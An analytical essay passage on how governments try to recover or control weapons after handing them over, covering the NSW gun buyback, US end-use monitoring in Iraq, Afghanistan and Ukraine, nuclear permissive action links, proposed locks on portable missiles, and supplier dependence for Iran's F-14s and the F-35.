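Two gunmen killed 15 people at a Hanukkah festival on Sydney's Bondi Beach on 14 December 2025. One of them legally owned six guns, according to The Queenslander's *Buyback bookings* (2026). In response, New South Wales limited most licence holders to four guns, and farmers, sport shooters and some others to ten. It also moved several faster-firing types into a more restricted class. The limit alone would still have let the attacker keep at least four guns. Other parts of the reform go further, such as restricting licences to Australian citizens, with some exceptions for New Zealanders.

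NSW could estimate how many guns the new rules affect because it has a register. *NSW first to get national gun buyback underway*, by Albanese, Minns and colleagues, puts the total at up to 274,000 guns, about 24% of those registered in the state, and about 50,000 licence holders. Standard payments run from $450 for an air rifle to $1,000 for a revolver or a centrefire rifle. From early 2027, owners of more valuable guns can apply for up to $10,000. At the standard rates, buying all 274,000 would cost about $120 million to $270 million, which the state and federal governments would split equally.

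The scheme opened on 2 November 2026. In the first month, owners handed in 1,949 guns and applied to hand in another 8,946, according to Xinhua's *Almost 2,000 guns surrendered in 1st month of buyback scheme* (2026). The guns surrendered are 0.7% of the 274,000 the government wants to buy, and the applications would bring that to 4%. Police would need to collect almost 23,000 a month to get them all in the planned 12 months. It is too early to call the scheme a failure, because only six police stations accepted guns in November, with 34 more due to join in December. The new limits have also not taken effect, so owners can still legally keep the guns covered by the scheme.

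The bigger difference from 1996 is that only NSW and the Australian Capital Territory (ACT) have joined. Queensland, Victoria, South Australia and the Northern Territory declined, while Western Australia had already run its own buyback in 2024 and Tasmania has pursued a separate scheme, according to The Point's *Public health experts warn Australia's patchwork gun laws put communities at risk* (2026). Queensland's premier cited the cost, among other reasons. South Australia's treasurer objected to paying a share because the federal government had paid for the whole 1996 buyback, according to SBS News' *National gun buyback push stalls as another state resists participation* (2026). The ACT held out until the federal government agreed to cover 75% of the main costs, according to Xinhua's *Australian capital joins gun buyback scheme* (2026). NSW has about 1.1 million registered guns and the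 ACT about 23,000, so the scheme operates in places with only about 27% of the country's legal guns.

The scheme also excludes unlicensed guns. People can surrender those through a permanent national amnesty, which took in more than 29,700 firearms and other weapons in its first two years, according to Dreyfus in *Thousands more weapons surrendered under Permanent National Firearms Amnesty*. This exclusion points to a general objection to gun buybacks, that the people who comply are mostly those who were least likely to shoot anybody. Peter Reuter and Jenny Mouzos made the point in the title of their 2003 study of the first programme, *Australia: A Massive Buyback of Low-Risk Guns*. The NSW Government responds that thieves take more than one legally owned gun a day in the state, and that these thefts are the main source of guns for the illegal market.

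### What the law adds to the money

A ban with a deadline gives owners less reason to wait. Stinger holders could wait in the hope that the CIA would raise its offer. Under a compulsory buyback, the price is fixed, no legal buyer at home will pay more, and after the deadline the owner gets nothing for the gun and may face a criminal charge. Canadian owners had declared about 51,000 guns when Wilson wrote on 27 March, and more than 67,000 when declarations closed four days later. Some of those late declarations must have come from people who would have preferred to wait longer. But a deadline has this effect only if owners believe it won't be moved, and Canada has now moved its deadline for compliance four times.

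With a register, NSW can contact each affected owner and compare the guns it receives with the guns on its list, so in a year it should be able to give a meaningful recovery rate. New Zealand could do neither for most of the guns it banned. But the guns missing from a register are often the ones police most want to find.

Unless a government closes off the supply, owners can use the compensation to buy the same capability again, as Afghan commanders could when they sold a Stinger and bought cheaper missiles. Australia cut off the supply of self-loading rifles effectively in 1996, since it banned imports and made few guns itself. Canada has left a larger gap by keeping the SKS legal to buy, a semi-automatic rifle that PolySeSouvient says killers have used more than any other model in recent mass shootings and murders of police officers. Import controls are also less effective once people can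 download files and print guns at home.

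## Monitoring exported arms in Iraq, Afghanistan and Ukraine

Police in New South Wales can look up a registered gun and go to its owner's address. A government that sends arms abroad can keep an equally detailed list, but the recipient is a foreign state with its own army, and inspectors can enter its depots only with its permission. Even if end-use monitoring locates every weapon, the supplier can recover them only by force or with the holder's consent.

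### Promises and checks

The United States has supplied arms and military services to more than 100 foreign partners, according to *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Recipients promise to keep the arms secure, to use them only for authorised purposes such as self-defence, and not to pass them on without American consent. They sign these terms in the contract for a particular sale or in a broader agreement between the two governments.

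Two programmes check on the promises. One of them, the State Department's Blue Lantern, covers arms that American companies sell directly to foreign buyers. Its staff can check a buyer before the department grants an export licence, before the goods ship, and after delivery. A bad result before shipment can stop the export, which avoids the need for a recall. Slightly under a third of the cases that Blue Lantern closed in fiscal year 2025 ended unfavourably, according to *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*, a summary of the department's annual report by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The rate for all exports should be lower, because the department picks cases that look risky.

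The Defense Department's Golden Sentry program monitors arms transferred from government to government. For most of these arms, American officials posted in the recipient's country need to make only one routine check every quarter, and they usually do so while visiting a base for another reason. GAO describes one official who realised from the markings on some American vehicles that the recipient might have moved them to a unit the United States had not approved.

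Enhanced monitoring applies to items, including Stingers, that contain sensitive technology, are easy to divert or would do serious harm in the wrong hands. Once a year, officials inspect the places where the recipient stores these items and count every one by serial number. One official told GAO that he also checked the seals on missile containers and examined the missile for tampering if a seal was broken. The CIA had no way to make such checks on the Stingers it gave to Afghan fighters.

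Golden Sentry is better at checking who has a weapon than at checking how it is used. An inspector who finds a rifle in its rack cannot tell whom a soldier shot with it last month. GAO found in 2022 that the programme's checks were not designed to catch recipients using arms for unauthorised purposes.

### When a recipient breaks its promises

US law bars further arms transfers to a country that commits a substantial violation, one that involves large quantities or has grave consequences. The bar lasts until the president finds that the violation has stopped and accepts assurances that it will not happen again. The president can also let sales continue by certifying that ending them would seriously harm American security, unless Congress overrules him. The penalty is therefore the loss of future deliveries. A supplier can ask for past deliveries back or withhold the spare parts they need,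 but the holder keeps the weapons unless it agrees to return them.

The United States rarely imposes the penalty. In February 2025 the Defense Department was tracking 158 possible violations, most of them reported since 2019. The State Department, which decides what counts as a violation, had reported three to Congress over the same period. It classed all three as not substantial, so none triggered the bar.

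The State Department did little or nothing about some reports. One entry in the tracker recorded that an adversary had obtained American equipment, including an anti-tank missile, and gave the missile's serial number. The tracker listed the case as closed, but the responsible official told GAO that he had never investigated it. Another official could not remember a report that an American military vehicle had gone to a terrorist organisation, although the case was still open after five years.

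GAO also examined 12 incidents, each involving a different country. While those incidents were under investigation, American officials approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to the 12 countries. Some of the incidents may have been minor, since a violation can be as small as the wrong lock on a storeroom door, and an investigation may find no violation. But the State Department could produce records of its findings for only two of the 12, so outsiders cannot tell how many were serious. GAO did find one case, outside the 12, in which the department paused security assistance to a partner that had transferred American arms to others without permission. The department also redirected millions of dollars it had planned to spend there.

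### Iraq: missing records, then a lost city

In 2007 GAO reported that the Defense Department could not account for about 190,000 weapons meant for Iraq's new security forces, roughly 110,000 of them AK-47 rifles and the rest pistols. This figure was the difference between the number of weapons the American training command said it had issued and the number in its own property records. The command had kept no central record of what it issued until December 2005. Many of the guns were probably with the soldiers and police who were supposed to have them, but nobody could show this or identify a stray gun by its serial number.

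The problem lasted for years. A 2016 US audit found nearly $1 billion of equipment in Iraq unaccounted for, according to *Illicit Weapons in Afghanistan*, a study by Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that traces weapons in war zones.

Better records would not have prevented the most conspicuous loss, which came when Islamic State took Mosul in June 2014 and Iraqi troops fled, leaving their American equipment behind. Haider al-Abadi, who became prime minister that September, later said that Iraq had lost 2,300 Humvees in that city alone. The United States knew very well who had the vehicles, and its aircraft then bombed some of them. Destroying weapons from the air is an expensive form of recall, and it works much better on Humvees in the open than on rifles hidden in houses.

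### Afghanistan: tracing guns after the fact

American records of the weapons given to Afghan forces were poor from the start. The United States bought many Soviet-designed weapons for these forces, mostly from Eastern Europe, because the Afghans knew how to use and repair them. Until July 2008, the US Army command that bought them did not require contractors to supply serial numbers. American staff in Kabul often just counted the pallets as they arrived at the airport. By 2014, a Pentagon database held 474,823 serial numbers of weapons for Afghan forces, but 43% of the entries were duplicates or had missing information.

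Conflict Armament Research investigators documented about 1,600 weapons in seven Afghan provinces between February 2019 and July 2021. Afghan forces had seized most of them from the Taliban, Islamic State's local branch and criminal groups. Only 3% were American-made, but that understates the share the United States paid for, because American-funded AK-type rifles have no outward sign of who paid for them.

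One of the seized guns was a Hungarian AMD-65 assault rifle that Afghan forces said they had taken from the Taliban in Herat province. The investigators sent its serial number to the Hungarian government, which replied that the rifle was one of 35,173 delivered in four shipments. The US Army had authorised the contract, and only the Afghan police were supposed to use the rifles. The investigators could trace the rifle no further because the American broker had filed for bankruptcy in 2013 and could not answer questions.

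The investigators noticed that Afghan records could sometimes identify a gun that troops had recovered from the Taliban, but had rarely listed it as missing before then. Officials with such records can explain a leak years later but have no chance to stop it. The investigators saw only what they could get access to, so their sample cannot show how common such leaks were, but it does show that the Taliban were getting guns from government stocks well before they took over those stocks.

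The Afghan government collapsed in August 2021. An official quoted in Washington Monthly that month believed the Taliban controlled more than 2,000 armoured vehicles and up to 40 aircraft. The Defense Department later estimated that about $7 billion of equipment the United States had given Afghan forces was still in the country. These totals overstate what the Taliban can use, because some of the equipment was already broken. Afghan forces had never learned to repair their American rifles or helicopters on their own. The Soviet-designed guns are a more lasting problem, because workshops in the region can easily make parts for them and ammunition is plentiful.

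Donald Trump has demanded the equipment back since January 2025, when he said that future American aid would depend on its return. The Taliban refused, treating the weapons as Afghanistan's own, and there is no public sign that any have been returned. The United States has little leverage, because the main penalty in the monitoring system is the loss of the next arms shipment, and the Taliban were not expecting one. Even if the Taliban changed their minds, they could return only what they still hold. American rifles were on sale in markets along the Pakistani border before Kabul fell, and Conflict Armament Research expected the captured stocks to cause a new boom in that trade. It concluded in 2021 that regaining control of the weapons was "nearly impossible".

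### Ukraine: a billion dollars overdue

Ukraine's case differs from the other two because its government still exists and wants American weapons. The United States committed more than $68 billion in arms and services to Ukraine between February 2022 and June 2026, according to the Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve (2026), who oversees the military operation that includes this aid. The arms include eight of the 21 types of equipment that require enhanced monitoring, among them Stingers, Javelin anti-tank missiles and night-vision devices.

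In January 2024, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles* reported that Ukraine had received $1.699 billion of equipment subject to this monitoring by June 2023, and that inventories were overdue for $1.005 billion of it. The report attributed the delays to too few Defense Department staff in Ukraine and at the transit hubs, limits on their travel, an unreliable database, and the lack of a procedure for monitoring in a war zone until December 2022, ten months after the invasion.

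An item can be overdue for inventory without being lost. The database marks it as overdue if nobody counts it within 90 days of its entry in the system, or within a year of the last count. A Javelin that a soldier fires in its second week in Ukraine becomes overdue on day 91 if nobody reports the serial number, and so does a stolen one. The $1 billion figure does not separate the two. The inspector general wrote that the evaluation did not cover whether anyone had diverted weapons.

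The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024) found that the overdue share fell from 60% to 12% in the year to the end of May 2024. Over the same period, the value of sensitive equipment sent to Ukraine grew to $2.61 billion, while the value of the overdue equipment fell to $200 million, or about 8% of the total.

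The main change was that Ukraine's armed forces began counting the equipment themselves and sending the Americans quarterly reports. American officials compared these reports with their own database and followed up on the differences. The US military services also began sending serial numbers ahead of each shipment, and crews at the transit hubs in Poland learned which items needed special treatment.

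Much of the backlog probably consisted of missiles that no longer existed. Two-thirds of the items still overdue in April 2024 had entered Ukraine in 2022, and nobody had counted 91% of those. More than half of the uncounted items were expendable, including Javelin and Stinger missiles, and Ukraine had not recorded the serial numbers of the ones it fired in the first two years. The inspector general therefore judged that Ukrainian troops had probably used many of them in combat. When Ukraine reports a missile as fired or destroyed, the Americans take it off the overdue list. This is reasonable, but it means that some of the improvement depends on Ukraine's reports being accurate.

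Ukraine also mistakenly reported 421 items as lost, destroyed or used up. It later found them in its own stocks, so they had not gone to the black market.

The largest remaining gap was in American-made arms that other countries had passed on to Ukraine with Washington's consent. The database had no inventory data for 30% of the sensitive items among them, because the State Department often approved transfers without telling the American office in Kyiv.

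None of these audits showed diversion. In mid-2026 the American military command for Europe still said that the Defense Department had found no credible evidence of illicit diversion or misuse, according to the Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve. That finding carries some weight after four years of war and close attention from Congress. However, it comes from the department that sends the weapons, and its inspectors cannot see much of what happens near the front. It also leaves out weapons that Russia captures in battle, which the United States does not count as illicit diversion. This definition is reasonable for judging whether Ukraine kept its promises, but the United States cannot recall a captured Javelin any more than a stolen one, and Russian engineers can take it apart.

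### Can anyone inspect an army at war?

The American defence office in Kyiv objected to the standard the inspector general applied. It wrote that normal inventories "are not practical in a dynamic and hostile wartime environment", according to ABC 17 News' *US did not properly track more than $1 billion worth of weapons*. It added that its staff could not have counted that much equipment even with unrestricted access. The Spokesman-Review reported that sensitive weapons often reached the front within days, and that an official from the office said there was no safe way to count them there. The January to March 2026 report by the Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve (2026) still listed security conditions and travel restrictions among the obstacles to in-person checks.

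It would make no sense to keep missiles from the front line just so that an inspector could find them in a depot. But much of what improved the monitoring figures in Ukraine took place far from the fighting. Staff in the United States can record a missile's serial number before it ships, and crews in Poland can scan it in transit. The Defense Department could also have written its wartime procedure before the war.

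Israel's record also suggests that war only partly explains the gaps in monitoring. The Pentagon had records for 69% of Israel's closely monitored equipment before the war in Gaza and for 44% in November 2024, according to Defense News' *Over $13 billion in US military aid to Israel improperly tracked* (2025). Investigators blamed both a staff shortage and the changed conditions. Monitoring in Ukraine had improved during the preceding year, despite a larger war, which The Intercept (2025) credits to more staff and more frequent checks.

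In Ukraine, the United States replaced some of its own inspections with reports from the country it was supposed to be inspecting. Those reports may well be honest, and American officials compare them with other records. But GAO's *DOD Should Improve Data for Both Defense Article Delivery and End-Use Monitoring* (2024) found that the Defense Department had never formally assessed how well this arrangement worked.

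### What the supplier gets from monitoring

Monitoring probably deters some theft. An officer who sells a missile takes a bigger risk if someone will ask for its serial number next quarter. The size of this effect is hard to measure. Deterrence could explain the lack of proven diversion in Ukraine, but the army's need for every missile it has would explain it equally well.

Up-to-date records also give the supplier an early warning. When officials in one country discovered during a count that some night-vision devices were missing, they could start asking questions while the loss was still recent. The first Ukrainian report of 2024 gave a much less timely warning, because nearly half of the sensitive items it listed as fired, lost or destroyed were gone before November 2023, some as early as February 2022.

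A documented violation gives the supplier grounds for stopping the next delivery, much as a company that monitors the users of a hosted AI model can find grounds for closing an account. This is the strongest form of control in the system, but it works only if the recipient wants more weapons and the supplier is willing to refuse them. Ukraine has a strong reason to keep its records in order because it depends on American interceptors and on foreign repair shops for its most complex weapons, while the Taliban have no such reason. Washington approved $46 billion in sales while investigations were open, which suggests that it often has other reasons to keep selling.

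Some American weapons come back from Ukraine. Damaged Javelin launch units and air-to-air missiles go to contractors in the United States, who repair them or remove their military functions, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Demilitarization of Damaged and Destroyed Defense Articles* (2025). Ukraine loses little by returning them, since a broken launcher is useless at the front and the contractor may be able to fix it.

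## Locks built into weapons before they are handed over

A technical lock can stop anyone from firing a missile without permission, whereas an inspector can report the missile missing but not prevent its use. The lock gives the supplier some control even if the recipient collapses, changes sides or turns inspectors away. But the supplier has to fit the lock before delivery, when it usually still trusts the recipient.

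### Coded locks on nuclear weapons

American nuclear weapons for NATO began arriving in Europe in September 1954. Allied pilots and missile crews would deliver some of them in a war, but until then American custodians had to stay with the weapons at all times. *Nuclear weapons sharing, 2023* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2023) reports that a congressional committee found in 1960 that this control was often more theoretical than real. Some allies could have launched weapons on their own, particularly those loaded on aircraft kept ready for takeoff at short notice. At one German airfield, the only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. He told visitors he would shoot the pilot if the plane tried to leave without permission, and Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

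President Kennedy stopped sending weapons to the allies until there were plans for locks. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, he wondered whether the existing arrangements were even legal. In June 1962 he ordered locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those assigned to American forces. The order, The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), came with a memo from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, who listed four things a lock might do:

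- stop a single deranged person from using a weapon
- meet the legal and political requirements for American control
- prevent unauthorised use by American or allied troops in a crisis or in combat
- make a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that had seized it.

Wiesner put these aims in order of technical difficulty. He thought the available hardware would probably be decisive against a deranged individual and would deter troops from misusing a weapon. It could not fully achieve the last aim, which matters most for a recall. Achieving it, he wrote, would require a weapon that destroyed itself when someone tried to bypass the lock. He recommended researching such a mechanism and thought the simpler locks were good enough to install in the meantime. Kennedy chose the broadest of five options, at an estimated cost of about $23 million, with installation due to finish in August 1964.

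Thomas Reed, a former secretary of the US Air Force, wrote that the defence secretary learned in 1974, during an armed conflict between two NATO members, that many of the smaller nuclear weapons still had no lock. Some commanders in the two countries wanted those weapons.

The Small Arms Survey describes the simplest form of a permissive action link as a pair of tamper-proof boxes. The outer box holds encrypted information that the weapon needs to work, and releases it only when it receives the right key. The inner box, deep inside the weapon, decrypts that information, so neither box is useful without the other.

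This design is much harder to bypass than a simple switch. If a lock only blocks or permits firing, a thief can try to replace it with a part that always permits firing. Replacing the inner box would not work that way, because the weapon would still lack the information. Encrypting a laptop's disk offers roughly the same protection. A thief can get past the login screen by moving the disk to another computer, but he cannot read an encrypted disk. How closely real nuclear locks follow this principle is classified. The early ones seem to have interrupted an arming circuit and relied on being buried so deep that a thief would have to take the weapon apart to reach them.

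Modern locks use codes of 6 or 12 digits and disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts. A six-digit code has a million possible values, so someone trying one every second would get through them all in under 12 days. If the weapon allowed only ten attempts, they would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of guessing the code.

A lock is useless if everyone knows the code. Bruce Blair, an American nuclear security expert, wrote that the unlock code at missile silos in the United States was set to eight zeros until 1977, and that this was apparently an open secret. His claim does not show that the locks in Europe were equally useless, but Wiesner had allowed for something similar in his memo. He wrote that commanders could give the combination to the American custodian beside the weapon, which would return both readiness and control to what they had been before the locks.

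The locks were also never the only safeguard. In 2023 the United States kept about 100 bombs in underground vaults at six bases in five European countries. At the Belgian base, for example, an American squadron secures and maintains the bombs and would hand them to Belgian pilots only on orders. The United States keeps the codes, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, and NATO describes American control and custody as "absolute". The United States had more than 7,000 weapons in Europe in 1971, and because it never gave up possession, it could take most of them home when it wanted to.

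The Small Arms Survey knows of no case in which an unauthorised user detonated a nuclear weapon, but it attributes this partly to guards and careful storage. A weapon's lock would matter most if the guards lost control of the base. This is a practical concern at Incirlik in Turkey, where Kristensen and colleagues estimate that the United States keeps 20 to 30 bombs. The Pentagon has reportedly reviewed plans to remove them for security reasons.

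### Why portable missiles are harder to lock

The Stingers that the CIA later tried to buy back had no such lock. In 2015 the Small Arms Survey studied whether designers could build one into portable anti-aircraft missiles, using the Stinger as its main example. It concluded that the components should not be an insurmountable problem. The time needed to unlock the missile is a bigger problem. Stinger operators train to activate the missile, track a target and fire within 10 seconds, and the battery runs for only 45 seconds, so a soldier who sees an attacking helicopter cannot wait for headquarters to send a code.

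One option is a battery that stops working after a fixed period. Designers could build one fairly easily, and soldiers would replace it when it expired. But batteries take a long time to make and buy, so the study considers lifespans of one to five years, and a thief could use the missile until the battery expired. Fighters have also improvised power supplies for the older SA-7. To prevent that, the missile's reusable firing unit, called a gripstock, would need an electronic check that accepts only approved batteries.

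A location limit would disable the missile outside an approved area. However, a satellite navigation receiver starting from scratch can take 15 minutes to find its position, 20 times as long as the Stinger's battery lasts. Keeping the receiver on standby would require another battery and regular maintenance, but armies expect to leave the missile in its case for years. The study instead proposes using the satellite signal only to tell the time, which takes less than a millisecond. A depot could periodically check the missile's location and load a new expiry date, after which the missile would not fire.

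Keys and codes are easier to fit into those few seconds, because a soldier could enter them hours or days before an expected attack. However, someone could steal an electronic key fob along with the missile. A more promising option, according to the study, is the friend-or-foe interrogator, a unit that Stinger operators wear on their belts to check whether an aircraft is friendly. Headquarters already loads new codes into the interrogator every few days and could renew permission to fire at the same time. But a Stinger can currently fire without the interrogator, and designers would have to change the gripstock considerably to make the missile depend on it.

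All these systems need people and equipment to renew the permission. An army would have to create keys, protect them, get them to units in the field and replace them when they expired. When the United States modernised its management of nuclear codes in the 1990s, it developed 14 custom tools, though it had far fewer nuclear weapons than the world has MANPADS. A unit that lost contact with headquarters might also be unable to renew the permission when it needed to fire its missiles.

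If a government that imports a weapon holds the renewal equipment, the lock protects against thieves but not against that government or anyone who overthrows it. If the supplier keeps the equipment, the buyer has to accept that a foreign country can disable its air defences by withholding renewal.

Someone who has the missile also has time to work on the lock. Aram Nerguizian, an analyst at a Washington think tank, warned that people who got hold of such weapons could quickly find ways to disable or deceive the chips. The study recommends borrowing a method from nuclear locks, in which the external device supplies data the missile needs to hit its target, such as guidance settings, so that a forged "yes" is not enough. Designers could also seal the electronics in hard resin or use parts that break when someone removes them. They would still have to decide what happens after several wrong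 codes. If the missile destroys itself, a thief can't use it, but a legitimate soldier who makes mistakes under fire would lose his missile too.

The study also considers a limit on targets, which needs no keys. Designers could program the guidance system not to engage large multi-engine aircraft while they climb after take-off, when airliners are most exposed. A thief could still use the missile against helicopters and fighters, but not against most airliners during that climb unless he altered the guidance software.

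Governments have already promised to use such features. In 2003 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates controls on arms exports, agreed to put launch controls into newly designed MANPADS as the technology became available to them. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe adopted the same wording, while the G8 countries agreed only to study whether it was feasible. The Wassenaar promise has two large loopholes, because a government can argue that the technology is not yet available or that the controls would make the weapon less effective for its legal user. In 2015 the Small Arms Survey found that apparently no MANPADS had a secure lock, partly because most producers had not introduced a new model since making the promise.

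Poland may be an exception. Its government confirmed that its Grom missiles have individual starting codes to prevent unauthorised use, the military news site TWZ reported in *Poland Sold Shoulder-Fired Anti-Aircraft Missiles With Coded Locks To Prevent Unauthorized Use*. How the codes work is not publicly known. Ukrainian authorities recovered one Grom launch tube in the Donbas region that appeared to have been fired. Whoever fired it may have had the code or found a way around it, so the evidence that the locks work is poor.

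The next opportunity to build in a lock is the Stinger's replacement. Lockheed Martin and Raytheon are developing competing designs, and the US Army wants to test others in 2027, according to *Army Widens Stinger Surface-To-Air Missile Replacement Search* (Trevithick, 2026). The promise covers these new designs, and adding a lock now would be much easier than changing finished missiles. A lock on the new missiles would not affect the thousands of older MANPADS already outside government control.

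### Iran's F-14s: a lock that took decades

A complex weapon can depend on its supplier even without a lock, because it needs spare parts, ammunition and expert maintenance. If the supplier cuts these off, the weapon gradually becomes useless, though the decline can be slow, as it was for the F-14 fighters the United States sold to Iran in the 1970s.

In 1974, the Shah of Iran agreed to buy 80 F-14s and 633 Phoenix long-range missiles for about $2 billion (Gunn, *How Iran got the F-14 Tomcat and kept it flying for decades*, 2026). Iran had received 79 of the aircraft when a revolution overthrew the Shah in 1979. The sale also included American training and ten years of spare parts (*Airstrikes may have destroyed Iran's last F-14s, ending a long, strange saga*, NPR report, republished by Michigan Public, 2026).

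The United States might have got the aircraft back without any lock. Iran's new government did not want to pay for them and discussed selling them back, directly or through a country such as Britain. In November 1979, Iranian students took American embassy staff hostage. President Carter imposed sanctions, partly to keep F-14 parts from reaching Iran. When Iraq invaded in September 1980, Iran decided it needed the aircraft.

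Iran kept 20 to 30 of its F-14s, or 25% to 38% of the fleet, flying during the eight-year war by taking parts from the others. Even so, by some estimates Iranian F-14s shot down more than 160 Iraqi aircraft. Even if this is exaggerated, the embargo failed to disarm Iran when the fighters mattered most. It worked better on ammunition, because Iran fired almost all its Phoenix missiles during the war and had to adapt a ground-launched missile to replace them.

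Iran also found other suppliers. In 1985 American authorities arrested eight people while investigating claims that thieves had taken F-14 parts from an aircraft carrier and sent them to Iran. The US government sold Iran F-14 parts during the Iran-Contra affair, a secret arms deal of the 1980s, according to Jalopnik's *Iran Was The Last Country Flying The F-14 Tomcat, Here's Why*. Arms dealers could also buy surplus parts from the US government and resell them to Iran. After the US Navy retired its last F-14s in 2006, the Pentagon had the aircraft shredded to keep their parts from reaching Iran.

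Meanwhile, Iranian engineers learned to copy some of the parts. Farzin Nadimi, an expert on Iran's military, told NPR that this effort also helped Iran's missile and drone programmes. If he is right, the embargo weakened an old military capability but helped create new ones.

Tom Cooper, an Austrian aviation analyst, estimates that about 10 of Iran's F-14s could still fly when war with Israel and the United States began in February 2026. This may be a little high, since Jalopnik gives a total of up to 10 in early 2024 and reports that Israel destroyed two in June 2025. Israel said that it destroyed several more in March 2026, although Cooper thinks that some of the targets in the Israeli footage were wooden decoys. In *US 'Maverick Act' hints at final destruction of Iran's Tomcat fleet*, Jennings (2026) writes that a US bill to restore a retired F-14 to flying condition suggests that none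 were left in Iran by late April. So the embargo had still not grounded the whole fleet after 47 years, and bombs probably destroyed the last of it. By then the aircraft were also obsolete, and a retired American F-14 officer told NPR that one "would have no chance" against a modern fighter.

### Ukraine's launchers and the F-35 dispute

A supplier can also leave out the part of a capability that worries it most. In 2022 the United States gave Ukraine HIMARS, truck-mounted launchers that normally fire both guided rockets and a larger missile called ATACMS. The rockets it supplied reach about 70 kilometres, while some versions of ATACMS reach 300. That December, the Wall Street Journal reported that the United States had altered the launchers so they could not fire ATACMS, as TWZ relates in *Ukrainian HIMARS Can’t Fire Long Range ATACMS Missiles*. American officials feared a wider war if Ukraine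 broke its promise not to strike Russian territory with American weapons.

Even if Washington sent no ATACMS missiles, Ukraine might have got some from one of the eight other countries that had them. The Pentagon would not comment on the report, and it is unclear whether the change was in the hardware or the software. If it was only in the software, the United States could presumably undo it fairly easily, which would suit a supplier that may change its mind, provided Ukrainian engineers could not undo it as well.

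In March 2025, after the United States abruptly stopped military aid and intelligence for Ukraine, European media asked whether it could also disable the F-35 fighters it had sold to allies. Belgium's defence chief said he had no indication that this was possible. Switzerland's government said that nobody could block its jets from outside. Lockheed Martin's *There Is No Kill Switch* reports that the Pentagon's F-35 office said, "There is no kill switch."

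No evidence contradicts that statement, but it leaves out most of what worries the buyers. According to TWZ's *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s*, nearly all F-35 operators depend on American support. They need spare parts from a supply chain that the United States and its contractors largely control. They must send many sealed electronic units back to approved facilities for repair. Before missions, they also load data files, prepared in the United States, that help the pilot avoid enemy air defences. The aircraft can fly without up-to-date files, but enemies are more likely to detect it and shoot it down. Fortune's *Trump's trade war could claim a new victim* (2025) quotes a warning that delayed updates could make an entire fleet inoperable.

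An F-35 fleet would probably deteriorate much faster than Iran's F-14s did, because its parts are harder to copy or smuggle and the information it needs goes out of date. Even the US military, with full access to the supply chain, has struggled to get enough parts to keep its F-35s available. This is still a prediction, and the closest precedent is Turkey, which the United States expelled from the programme in 2019, before it took delivery of the jets it had paid for. The expulsion worked completely because the United States only had to withhold the jets rather than recall them. Turkey has since flown a stealth fighter of its own.

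Israel is the only operator that has negotiated its way out of much of this dependence. It can install its own software, do its own heavy maintenance and fly without the American-run network, but it still needs parts from abroad. According to the aviation writer Bill Sweetman, quoted by TWZ, Britain asked for its own laboratory to reprogram the mission data, and the United States refused in 2009.

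### What a lock needs in order to hold

Kennedy could add locks to weapons already in Europe only because Americans still had custody of them. The CIA could not have done the same to Stingers in Afghan hands, because a holder willing to bring his missile in for a lock could have sold it back instead. The supplier therefore has to install the lock before giving up possession, and pay for it before anyone knows whether the recipient will become an enemy.

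A lock also has to control something the weapon cannot work without and the holder cannot get elsewhere. The best nuclear locks seem to meet this condition. Spare parts for the F-14 met it only partly, because Iran could strip them from other aircraft, smuggle them or make them. Safeguards trained into a published AI model meet it even less well, because anyone who downloads the model gets everything needed to run it without them.

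Permission to use the weapon has to expire by itself, and the supplier has to keep the means of renewing it. A missile with an expiry date stops working wherever it is, whereas a remote kill switch needs a signal to reach the weapon, which is difficult if someone has hidden the weapon in a cave or removed its antenna. The lock takes longer to work if the supplier hands over more at the start. Iran began with ten years of spare parts, and although it used them up quickly in the war, they helped its F-14s through the period when it needed them most. A supplier that expected trouble would have delivered parts a few months at a time.

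The hardest condition to meet is probably that buyers and soldiers have to accept these terms. American commanders resisted nuclear locks for years. They accepted them partly because the locks let them spread weapons out in a crisis, beyond the reach of a Soviet attack, without losing control of them. A lock on an infantry unit's missiles offers no such benefit and makes them more likely to fail when an aircraft attacks. F-35 buyers accept their dependence because no other Western fighter in large-scale production offers the same abilities. Justin Bronk, a British airpower analyst, thinks Britain would need a decade and vast investment to build a credible force without the F-35.

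The supplier also harms itself if it uses its control. Cutting off an F-35 customer would break contracts, and it could disrupt the supply chain for everyone else, because companies in several allied countries make parts of the aircraft. Fortune reported in March 2025 that Canada and European countries were reconsidering their purchases, even though the United States had not cut off any F-35s.

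## Nuclear warheads that were returned and nuclear designs that were copied

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, Ukraine inherited the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal. It included about 1,900 strategic warheads, for missiles and bombers that could reach the United States, and some 2,500 shorter-range tactical warheads. By 1 June 1996, Ukraine had returned every warhead to Russia. Belarus and Kazakhstan also gave up their Soviet warheads, after much less argument.

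### Who controlled the warheads in Ukraine

The tactical warheads left Ukraine first. Leonid Kravchuk, Ukraine's president, halted the shipments in March 1992 because he had no guarantee that Russia was dismantling the weapons. The shipments resumed within a month, after Russia agreed to let Ukrainians watch the dismantling. In early May, Kravchuk told reporters in Washington that about half the warheads had gone, and the next day he said that all had gone except those of the disputed Black Sea Fleet. One possible explanation, according to Steven Pifer's *The Trilateral Process* (2011), is that Russia had removed the warheads without keeping Ukrainian officials informed. Pifer, a former US diplomat, worked on the negotiations, so he may be inclined to see them as a success.

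Both governments said that launching a strategic missile from Ukraine required orders from both Russian headquarters and the Ukrainian president. American officials assumed that Russians guarded the spare warheads in storage, with Ukrainian guards outside. In autumn 1993 they learned that all the guards were Ukrainian. Russian commanders did not seem worried, because they had served with these men in the Soviet forces, but they had removed the firing devices from the stored warheads as a precaution.

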